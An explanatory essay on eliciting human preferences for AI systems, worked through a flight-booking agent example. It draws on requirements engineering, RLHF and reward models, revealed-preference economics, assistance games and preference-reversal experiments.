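# Requirements Elicitation and Constructed Preferences: Specifying What AI Systems Should Do

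## What it takes to tell a system what to do

Requirements elicitation means finding out what people want from a system, so that engineers can build it or the system can act for them. Software engineers have a discipline for this, with its own methods and standards. Economists and psychologists study much the same activity when they ask people to rate things, price them or choose between them. Elicitation now matters for AI too, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel, with little supervision) have to work out what someone means from a few typed words or a record of past behaviour.

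Specifying what a system should do is hard because the same person may give different answers depending on the wording of the question, the options on the screen and what they have learned since they were last asked. They may have a stable preference that the questions measure badly, or they may be forming one on the spot. Better measurement would help with a stable preference, but if people form their preferences as they answer, it is much less clear what there is to measure.

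The *principal* is the person a system acts for, and *elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what someone wants, such as an interview, a rating, a price or a choice. Economists have long worried about agents who pursue their own goals against the principal's interests. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, point to a newer version of the problem, in which an agent with no goals of its own still fails the principal because the principal cannot fully say what they want.

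### The cheapest flight to Washington

In one example, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent finds one with an extremely long layover. The traveller would rather have avoided the layover but never ruled it out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

Some numbers help here (the dollar figures are invented for illustration). Flight A costs $900 and has a 14-hour layover. Flight B costs $1,400 and has a 2-hour layover. Suppose each hour of waiting costs the traveller *w* dollars, counting tiredness, lost time and airport food. Then

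total cost = price + *w* × layover hours

which comes to 900 + 14*w* for A and 1,400 + 2*w* for B.

| Value of *w* | Flight A | Flight B | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour | $1,180 | $1,440 | A |
| $42 an hour | $1,488 | $1,484 | nearly a tie |
| $60 an hour | $1,740 | $1,520 | B |

B costs $500 more and saves 12 hours, so the exact break-even point is 500/12, or about $41.67 an hour.

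Taken literally, "cheapest" means that *w* is zero, which makes A the easy winner. An agent that buys A has followed its instruction, but whether it has helped the traveller depends on the actual value of *w*, which nobody mentioned. That one missing number is enough to cause the problem, even in a formula this crude. The formula omits baggage and refund terms and counts every hour equally, although the fourteenth hour in an airport, at four in the morning, is probably worse than the second.

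To learn *w*, the agent could go by a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want, in words, ratings or answers to hypothetical questions. Examples are "the cheapest flight" and "I'd pay about $30 to skip an hour of waiting". It could also go by a *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers a person wants from the choices they make. Suppose the agent finds in last year's bookings that the traveller, faced with two flights just like these, took B. If the formula holds, then 1,400 + 2*w* was less than 900 + 14*w*, so *w* is above about $42. This choice sets no upper limit, so *w* could be 45 or 400. If the traveller also chose B over a $1,500 flight with a 1-hour layover, then 1,400 + 2*w* was less than 1,500 + *w*, so *w* is below $100.

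So two choices show that *w* is between $42 and $100, provided that the traveller noticed all the options, was paying with their own money and feels the same about airports this year. Ellis and Huang observe that words can in principle be as precise as anyone likes, while a handful of choices usually cannot pin down a preference. Yet in their experiment on choices between lotteries, an AI agent that saw people's past choices predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that read their written instructions.

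### Instructions, choices and ratings

AI systems learn what people want through three main channels, and most systems in wide use draw on more than one.

The most familiar way to tell a system what to do is through written instruction and conversation. A traveller types a request, the agent acts on it or asks a question ("how long a layover would you put up with?"), and the reply becomes part of the instruction. Often the traveller is not the only one giving instructions. If an employer's booking tool caps fares at $1,000 and the employee asks for a short layover, the agent needs a way to decide which instruction governs when no flight satisfies both. Anthropic counts three kinds of "principals" for its Claude models: the company itself, the operators who build products on them, and the end users. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It says the core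 of the spec is a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

Observed choices include purchases and clicks, as well as fainter traces such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they ask the same question twice. Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning technique, works backwards from behaviour to a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome. In the flight example, that would mean estimating *w* from past bookings, as above, but with many more bookings and unknowns. The fainter traces can be hard to interpret, since a closed tab might mean satisfaction or disgust. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, warns that developers may use them without examining how the measurements interact with the setting that produced them.

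Ratings, by contrast, shape the model before the traveller uses it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the best-known version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which had been trained to do little besides predict the next word of web text, and hired about 40 contractors.

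The contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate those answers. Next, the model produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer by giving each answer a single score. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

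The middle step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' picks.

It worked well. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues note that the model had learned to match the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. The contractors' preferences were stated, even though they were picking between options, because a contractor who ranks two travel replies doesn't have to take the trip. The contractor also doesn't know this traveller's *w*. A model might learn from ratings that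 it is good practice to mention a 14-hour layover before buying a ticket, but it can't learn from them whether this traveller would mind the layover.

The winning answer also only has to beat the others on the screen, so, as Lambert notes, the data records a winner even when every answer is wrong. RLHF is no longer all of the training that follows a model's first exposure to text. It now sits between instruction tuning, which teaches by example, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. No checker exists that can confirm B was the right flight the way one can confirm a sum. Many newer projects also replace the human raters with AI ones.

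### What a requirements engineer does

Software developers had to deal with unstated wants long before chatbots existed, and requirements engineering developed in response. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's *Requirements Engineering* (2000) judges a software system's success by how well it meets its purpose. It describes requirements engineering as the process of discovering that purpose by identifying the people with a stake in the system, finding out what they need, and writing it down in a form that others can analyse and build from. The field's international standard, quoted in *Digital requirements engineering with an INCOSE-derived SysML meta-model* (2024), describes it as a function that mediates between a system's acquirer and its supplier. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Requirements Engineering* repeats a distinction from Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software economics, that requirements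 are about "designing the right thing" and the rest of software engineering is about "designing the thing right".

Suppose a company wants a booking agent for its staff. A requirements engineer would interview travellers and the finance office, read the travel policy, watch people book trips, and perhaps show them a rough prototype to see what they complain about. Watching matters because experts know a great deal that they cannot put into words, so, as Nuseibeh and Easterbrook point out, their answers to an analyst may not match what they do. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook also explain that the field prefers the word "elicitation" to "capture" because "capture" suggests that requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions. The engineer then has to model the requirements, get the parties to agree on them (the finance office and the travellers may well disagree), and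 revise them as the company changes.

The field's central distinction is between a requirement and a specification, although *The role of formalism in system requirements* (2019) finds that definitions vary even within a single reference work. Here, following a 1997 paper by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, a *requirement* is a condition that must hold in the world for the work to count as successful, and a *specification* is the description of behaviour that a builder or system has to satisfy. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout that borrows their definitions, explains them by separating wishes from facts. A requirement is a wish that describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A specification is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Domain knowledge describes the world as it is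 with or without the machine.

In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) illustrates the gap between a requirement and a specification with a building that only authorised people should enter. A computer cannot sense authority, so the specification tells it to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This satisfies the requirement only if authorised people have passwords, remember them and keep them secret. These assumptions may hold in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they keep forgetting them, the building is not secure even though the software meets its specification.

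The flight example has the same structure. An agent can satisfy the specification "Buy the lowest fare." If the traveller has a meeting in Washington on Monday morning, the requirement is to be there in time and awake. Satisfying the specification meets that requirement only on the assumption that the cheapest flight arrives early enough.

### What a late correction costs

Nuseibeh and Easterbrook report that most of this work happens early in a project because there is evidence that misunderstood or omitted requirements cost more to fix later. This is plausible because later work builds on earlier work, so changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user manual.

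Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put the cost of fixing a problem after delivery at "often 100 times" the cost of fixing it during requirements and design. They added the word "often" themselves and gave a ratio closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, but readers have tended to remember the figure of 100.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that mistakes are harder to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related work. One table, circulated as a summary of nine studies, included only one with real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. They also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the time taken to fix mistakes found later. A mistake from the requirements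 stage took a median of 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

That result is limited because every project used the same development method, which relies heavily on early review, and most were short. The data also stops at delivery, while the hundredfold figure is supposed to apply after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, which these projects don't show. That seems a fair but partial answer. It undermines the steep curve as a general law of software development, but the evidence on the cost of correcting errors after delivery is still old reports whose raw data nobody can now check. Late corrections probably do cost more in many projects, but the evidence doesn't support planning around a particular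 multiplier.

The traveller's example doesn't require a multiplier. Correcting a mistake about layovers takes one more sentence of conversation before the purchase, but the mistake can cost up to $900 afterward if the ticket is nonrefundable.

### What elicitation might be finding

Whether one more sentence of conversation would have helped depends on what there was to find out. RLHF assumes, as Lambert states openly, that human preferences exist in some form. On the simplest view, the traveller has a *w* before anyone asks, and elicitation uncovers it with more or less error. A rival view holds that people build their preferences while being asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. The result is called a *constructed preference*, and the classic evidence for it is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Requirements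 engineers add that part of what the agent must get right lies in the task and may never have occurred to the traveller. Looking back on the work with Jackson, Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". If flight A lands after the meeting has started, for example, it is the wrong flight whatever the value of *w*.

These views lead to different answers to four disputed questions. The first is whether people have stable preferences beneath their changing answers. The second is whether a system can learn more from people's choices than from their words. The third, on which analysts and AI developers disagree, is whether questioning people improves their requirements or distorts them. The fourth is whether an agent should serve a person's original goal or their later one, for example when a traveller asks for the cheapest flight but wants flight B after talking to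 the agent for ten minutes.

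## The view that people have preferences and elicitation uncovers them

On this view, the traveller's *w* is a fact about the traveller, like their height, so when two measurements of it disagree, the sensible response is to measure again. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) points out that standard economic theory likewise assumes people choose according to a stable ranking that represents their true preferences.

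Defenders of the view know that people contradict themselves. They attribute these contradictions to inexperience or random error, and have made both explanations detailed enough to test.

### Reading preferences off purchases

In the early twentieth century, economists explained people's purchases by saying that buyers maximised "utility", or satisfaction, which nobody could measure. When asked what utility was, some could only reply that people would not have behaved as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), summarised this theory as "people do what they do".

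Samuelson had proposed a solution in 1938, which was to start from people's purchases. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the basket they bought. To infer this preference, an economist needs only the prices and the quantities bought.

The idea needs a consistency condition, because without one any behaviour at all would count as revealing a preference. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys basket 1 when basket 2 is affordable must not buy basket 2 on another occasion when basket 1 is affordable. Here is a traveller who breaks it, with invented prices for museum tickets and restaurant meals on two trips:

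| | Ticket price | Meal price | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | $10 | $20 | 2 tickets, 4 meals | $100 | $80 |
| Trip 2 | $20 | $10 | 4 tickets, 2 meals | $100 | $80 |

On each trip, the traveller could have bought the other trip's basket and had $20 left over. If the traveller has any use for that $20, no single ranking of baskets is consistent with both purchases.

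Two purchases are therefore enough to refute the theory for a given person, as Samuelson wanted. With more than two goods, people can also contradict themselves in longer loops (A over B, B over C, C over A), and in 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker published a stronger axiom that rules these out. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Sydney Afriat later proved a kind of converse, that any finite record of purchases without such loops fits some well-behaved utility function.

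Passing the test can mean very little, though, because Isaac notes that it can't detect inconsistency when the budgets don't overlap. If the traveller's spending doubles between trips while prices barely move, they couldn't have afforded the later basket on the first trip, so nothing they buy on the second can contradict the earlier purchase.

The same test applies to layovers. A traveller who picks flight B over flight A reveals a *w* above about $42 an hour. If a month later they refuse to pay $300 to shorten a layover by ten hours, that implies a *w* below $30, and no single value fits both choices. Either *w* has changed, the traveller made a mistake, or the formula omits something they care about, such as the airline.

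Samuelson's position in 1938 was more radical than the view this section describes. He complained that much of even the most modern theory still showed traces of the utility concept, which economists had by then repudiated or ignored, and he aimed to define preferences by choices and leave mental states out altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely declined to follow him, and most now seem to treat a preference as a ranking in the mind for which choices are evidence. Elicitation can uncover preferences only on this later reading, because if preferences are just patterns in choices, there is nothing behind the choices to find.

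### Learning what one likes

The best-known account of inexperience is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis is that each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions don't necessarily reveal them. Biases can sway people who face an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and practice, they arrive at what Plott called "considered choices", which reflect their stable underlying preferences.

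Suppose someone who has never spent 14 hours in an airport tells the agent that avoiding an hour of waiting is worth $20 to them. After two 14-hour layovers, they say it is worth $60. On Plott's account, their preferences stayed the same, and $20 was a poor guess at how much they would dislike the wait.

Reflection can sometimes substitute for experience. In emails to Sugden in 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described an informal study in which people imagined losing either a theatre ticket or the same amount in cash, and said whether they would then pay for a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes after considering the lost cash. People who took the questions in the opposite order said yes and stuck to it. Kahneman thought they recognised one of the two answers as truer to themselves. But he also described a problem about saving lives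 in which people who saw that their answers conflicted were dumbfounded and had no sense that either answer was the real one. So reflection seems to resolve only some contradictions.

*Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) shows how to test Plott's hypothesis by recording the order in which people make their choices. Without such a test, a defender could explain away any inconsistent choice by saying that the person needed more practice. In Ferreira and Gravel's models, a person settles on a definite preference between two options only after trying both. A traveller's choice between two airlines may change any number of times until they have flown with both, but further changes after that would contradict the hypothesis. Ferreira and Gravel call the experimental evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

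Delaney and colleagues asked what discovery would look like if the hypothesis were true. They recruited 646 people online to play a shopping game with fictional fruits. The experimenters gave each fruit a true value between 50 and 80 points, which they hid from the player. The player saw only a rough guess, off by up to 25 points in some versions and 49 in others, and learned the true value by buying one unit. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points. The experimenters converted the points to real money at the end.

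Players reversed their choices, mostly in the early rounds, and then settled down, as Plott would expect. But they did so before they had learned everything. If a fruit is worth 75 and the starting guess is 55, a player who thinks only about the current round buys bread instead and never finds out the fruit's value. If the fruit is worth 55 and the guess is 75, the player buys it, is disappointed and corrects the guess. Experience therefore removes over-optimism faster than it removes pessimism, and the players ended up too pessimistic about the fruits they had never tried.

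This experiment can't show that real people have preferences to discover, because the experimenters supplied the preferences. It does show that steady choices are weak evidence that someone has finished discovering their preferences. If a booking agent sees a traveller take the same route thirty times, the traveller may have chosen it after careful thought, or may have once guessed wrong about the alternative and never tried it.

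Kahneman made a different objection to Plott in a comment published in 1996. Plott used the rational model to explain whatever it could and used psychology only to explain the deviations. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studies illusions and takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue can also explain their accurate judgments. This seems right as advice about method, but the comparison also helps Plott a little, because distance in fog is a real quantity that people can judge well or badly. The two sides disagree about whether *w* is that kind of quantity.

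### Treating wavering as noise

Revealed preference in its original form doesn't allow for mistakes, since a single contradiction between choices rules out any consistent ranking. Random utility models allow for them by adding an error term. Each option has a fixed value *r*, to which a random disturbance is added at the moment of choice, perhaps because the person is tired or misreads the screen. The person chooses A over B whenever A's value plus its disturbance is higher than B's value plus its disturbance.

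How often that happens depends on the shape of the disturbances. If they are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that reward models use:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Suppose a person faces the same two options many times and picks A in 75% of cases. Setting the formula equal to 0.75 gives e^−(*r*A − *r*B) = 1/3, so the difference in value is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model treats the other 25% of choices as noise around this fixed difference, rather than as changes of mind or evidence that the person has no preference. Without those choices, the analyst couldn't tell how strong the preference was, because the best-fitting difference would be infinite if the person picked A every time.

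To convert these units into dollars, suppose the traveller's *w* is $60, so flight A's total cost is $220 more than flight B's, and they choose B 75% of the time. Then 1.1 units correspond to $220, and one unit is worth about $200. If *w* were $42, with the same amount of noise, the difference in cost would be $4 and the traveller would choose B about 50.5% of the time. In this model, people waver most when the options are close in value, which matches ordinary experience and is a large part of the model's appeal.

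Choices between one pair of flights can't separate the preference from the noise, because a *w* of $100 with about three times as much noise would also produce 75%. Varying the price can separate them. If the agent could raise B's fare until the traveller chose each flight half the time, the difference between the fares divided by the 12 hours saved would equal *w*, however noisy the traveller's choices were. With a *w* of $60, that happens when B costs $1,620.

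The model also doesn't let an analyst dismiss every inconsistency as noise. If a person prefers A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the differences in value add up, so they should prefer A to C by nine to one, or 90% of the time. Someone who instead preferred C to A by three to one would have circular preferences, which no set of fixed values could produce.

When developers train a reward model with this formula, they penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater picked. If three raters in four prefer answer A, the average penalty is about 0.69 when the model scores the answers equally, 0.56 when it scores A higher by 1.1, and 0.80 when it scores A higher by 3. So training pushes the gap toward 1.1. The dissenting rater's choice makes the gap smaller but is compatible with the assumption that each answer has one true score.

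That assumption can hide differences between people. The same 75% could come from people who all waver in the same way or from a population in which a quarter reliably want B, and the gap is 1.1 either way. The error also has to be random. If asking for a price pushes most people in one direction and asking for a choice pushes them in the other, collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

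### A machine that starts out unsure

Bradley–Terry covers a choice between two options, but a person booking a trip or making breakfast takes many actions in a row. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such sequences by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly optimally. A common version assumes that people are "noisily expert", choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and separating a person's goals from their errors requires some assumption about how they err.

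Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two further problems. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of serving the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. The harder problem is that a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, which doesn't fit a method that assumes the person is just doing the task.

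They therefore recast the problem as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter *θ* that describes what the human wants. At the start only the human sees *θ*, though both know how likely each possible value is. The players then act, each watching the other, and the robot updates its beliefs about *θ*. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

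In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, with every *θ* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, the human makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot concludes that *θ* is somewhere below 0.5, so its best choice is to make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. Making 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes that to mean "about equal", the human loses 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, demonstrating what an expert would do alone is not the best way to teach a robot, even one that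 expects an expert demonstration.

Such a machine is more attractive than one that maximises whatever it was first told, because it has a reason to pay attention to the person and to treat its current guess as provisional. But only the robot is uncertain. In the formal definition, *θ* is "static" and the human observes it from the start. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still has an objective that the human knows and the robot has to infer.

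Models with several people also assume that preferences already exist. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several humans, each of whom may have an incentive to mislead it about what they want. To mislead the robot in this way, each person must already know their own payoffs.

### What one question is worth

If the answer exists, an agent can calculate how much it should be willing to pay for it. Suppose the booking agent assigns equal probability to the traveller's *w* being $20 or $60 an hour. The formula in the flight example gives the total costs.

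| | *w* = $20 | *w* = $60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy flight A | $1,180 | $1,740 | $1,460 |
| Always buy flight B | $1,440 | $1,520 | $1,480 |
| Ask, then buy the better flight | $1,180 | $1,520 | $1,350 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should buy A, at an expected cost of $1,460. If it asks and gets a true answer, it buys A for the patient traveller and B for the impatient one, which lowers the expected cost to $1,350. The question is therefore worth up to $110, and the agent should ask unless the interruption would cost the traveller more than that.

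The question is worth less when the agent already has a good record of the person's choices. If past bookings make it 90% sure that *w* is $20, the question is worth only $22, because the answer has a 10% chance of changing the purchase, and the change would save $220.

How much the question is worth also depends on how accurate the answer is. Suppose the traveller, faced with the original even odds, names the right value 75% of the time. The expected cost after asking is then $1,410, and the question is worth $50. The break-even accuracy is about 54%. Below that, the agent should buy flight A whatever the traveller says, so the question is worth nothing.

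Apart from the interruption, asking never makes things worse in this calculation, because the agent can always ignore a useless answer. That holds only if the question doesn't change *w*. If hearing about the 14-hour layover changes the traveller's *w* from $20 to $60, there is no single true *w* for scoring both columns of the table, and the $110 is meaningless.

### Reasons to think the answer is already there

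The approaches described so far assume that the answer exists before the question is asked. In Plott's hypothesis, the answer is a preference that the person hasn't yet discovered, and in the assistance game it is a parameter that the human knows from the first move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when someone can't yet rank two options, there may be exactly one way to complete their ranking, which they could discover by introspection or some other means, but there may also be several ways or none. Treating elicitation as discovery assumes that there is exactly one way for most of the questions that matter.

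A good reason to assume that people have preferences is that theories built on this assumption predict well. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott conceded that direct experimental tests can reject rational choice theory, but argued that economists keep it because no rival accomplishes as much. Successful models of bidding and speculation use the theory, and economists have used it to design new institutions that solved specific problems.

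Successful predictions don't quite establish that preferences exist, for a reason Samuelson gave. Physicists can usefully describe a ball rolling down a slope "as if" it were minimising a certain quantity, but nobody concludes that the ball is trying to minimise anything. Similarly, a market might behave as if its buyers had fixed preferences when few of them do. For an agent that serves one traveller, the success of a market model is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that the traveller has fixed preferences.

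Delaney and colleagues cite work by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, who found that people seem fairly good at predicting how much they will enjoy an experience when it is familiar and immediate. This would be hard to explain if people had no stable tastes to predict. The same literature review also includes many studies in which people misjudge their future tastes or happiness, so the finding doesn't apply to every kind of choice.

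Probably the best evidence comes from choices with feedback. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had people choose repeatedly between lotteries of the kind that produces the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates the standard theory of decisions under risk. The violations became less common when people saw how their choices turned out, but not when they repeated the choices without feedback. If habit alone made people more consistent, repetition should have been enough. The result therefore suggests that they were learning something from the feedback, although part of what they learned may have been how lotteries work and not what they wanted from them.

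The case for an existing *w* is therefore strongest for someone who flies from Melbourne to Washington every month and has sat through both kinds of layover. The same evidence gives much less reason to think that a person booking the trip for the first time had any particular value of *w* before the agent asked.

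## The view that preferences are built while people are asked

A traveller who has never flown from Melbourne to Washington may have no *w* until the agent asks for one. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) quotes a joke about baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to illustrate this. One umpire says, "I call them as I see them", which assumes that each pitch was a ball or a strike before he spoke. Another says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", which means that his call makes the pitch a ball or a strike. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preferences mostly supported this umpire's view.

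The disagreement is testable. A pan balance and a sliding scale show the same stone to be heavier because the stones have weights before anyone measures them. If preferences also exist before anyone asks about them, equivalent ways of asking should rank the options the same way. The best-known evidence against this principle, called *procedure invariance*, comes from people placing bets.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

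The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first ran their experiments on college students, then moved to a balcony of the Four Queens Casino, where a professional dealer ran the game with a computer and a roulette wheel. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports on 44 people who completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours. The players used their own money, though nearly all chose chips worth 5 or 10 cents.

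In the first half of the game, players chose between two bets and played the one they picked. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips | +9 chips |

In the second half, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The roulette wheel then generated a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise played it. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because they may miss a good offer if they ask too much, or have to sell for less than the bet is worth to them if they ask too little.

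For the pair in the table, players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

Over all ten pairs of favourable bets, the figure was 81% (185 of 229 cases). When players had chosen the long shot, they priced it higher in 90% of cases. A player's choice therefore poorly predicted which bet they would price higher, although both tasks were supposed to measure the same thing.

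Some of this could be the random error that the previous section described. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that no reasonable error rate would explain so lopsided a pattern, though they never repeated a question and so couldn't measure the error directly. They did rule out the possibilities that players overpriced long shots because they hoped to gain by it, or because they enjoyed playing and wanted to avoid selling. The game also included mirror-image bets that lost money on average, and the reversals on those bets were in the opposite direction. Of the players who chose the bet with the large possible loss, 76% later valued it below the alternative, usually by offering more to get rid of it. Neither a habit of asking high prices nor a taste for gambling would explain this reversal.

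### What a reversal implies

Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but prices it at 10 chips and the long shot at 20. An experimenter can sell this player the long shot for 20 chips, let them swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for 10. The player has lost 10 chips without playing either bet, and will lose 10 more if the trades are repeated and their answers stay the same. Slovic recounts that some people in the 1971 experiments persisted, making them what economists call "money pumps".

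Economists worried about reversals because of what they imply about preferences in general. Let H be the safer bet, with its high probability of winning, and L the long shot. Let C(H) and C(L) be the prices a person sets on them. The symbol ≻ means "preferred to" and ~ means "exactly as good as". A preference reversal is then the combination

H ≻ L and C(L) > C(H).

If procedure invariance holds, the price someone sets on a bet is the amount of cash they would find exactly as good as the bet in a straight choice. So H ~ C(H) and L ~ C(L), which gives the chain

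C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L).

Now suppose preferences are also transitive, so that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* prefers *x* to *z*. Then the person prefers C(H) to C(L), that is, 10 chips to 20. Since people prefer more money to less, at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

Preference reversals could mean that preferences are intransitive or that procedure invariance fails, and the difference matters a good deal. People could have intransitive preferences before anyone asks, and some economists responded to the reversals with theories of that kind. If procedure invariance fails, the ordering depends on how the person is asked, and an elicitor has no obvious way to tell which ordering is the person's own.

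The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, hoped to avoid both conclusions. For *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, any of which might make the reversals irrelevant to economics. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led people to behave oddly. Grether and Plott ran the sessions as economists, added incentives, and controlled for income and the order of the tasks. They also let people say they were indifferent and tested whether people were treating the price question as a bargaining game, but to their surprise the reversals remained.

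Other economists tried larger payoffs, and one put the cash on a desk in front of the participant. These changes made reversals somewhat rarer but didn't remove them. Later experimenters removed them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, worked out how to tell which assumption had failed. They added a cash amount that fell between a person's two prices and had the person choose between the cash and each bet. For the player who prefers the safer bet but prices it at 10 chips against 20 for the long shot, the cash might be 15 chips. There are four possible results:

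| 15 chips or the long shot? | 15 chips or the safer bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 15 chips | Intransitive choices |
| 15 chips | 15 chips | Long shot overpriced |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced |
| 15 chips | Safer bet | Both mispriced |

In the top row, the player's choices are circular, since the player also prefers the safer bet to the long shot. In the other rows, the choices are consistent with one another, and only the prices are inconsistent with them. For instance, someone who takes 15 chips over the long shot can't really find the long shot as good as 20 chips.

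Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. Theories that do not assume transitivity therefore explain only a small part of the pattern. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is higher than the choices imply, and Slovic warns against concluding that the choices show what people truly prefer.

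### How the method of asking changes the answer

The earliest explanation was *anchoring and adjustment*. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not far enough. Suppose two bets are each worth 9 chips on average, and someone covers only 80% of the distance from the prize to that value. They price the long shot, which has a prize of 79 chips, at 23, and the safer bet, which has a prize of 12, at 9.6. A choice between the two bets has no such starting point, so the large prize influences it less.

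A more general explanation, *scale compatibility*, is that people give more weight to a feature when it comes in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both amounts of money, while a probability takes extra work to convert into money. A question about money also draws attention to money. When experimenters tracked what people looked at on a screen, those who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. Those who didn't reverse showed little difference.

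If matching units cause reversals, replacing cash prizes with other kinds should make reversals rarer. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This strongly supports scale compatibility as one cause, but 24% is still a lot of reversals. Perhaps people convert a dinner into dollars fairly easily, or perhaps reversals also have other causes.

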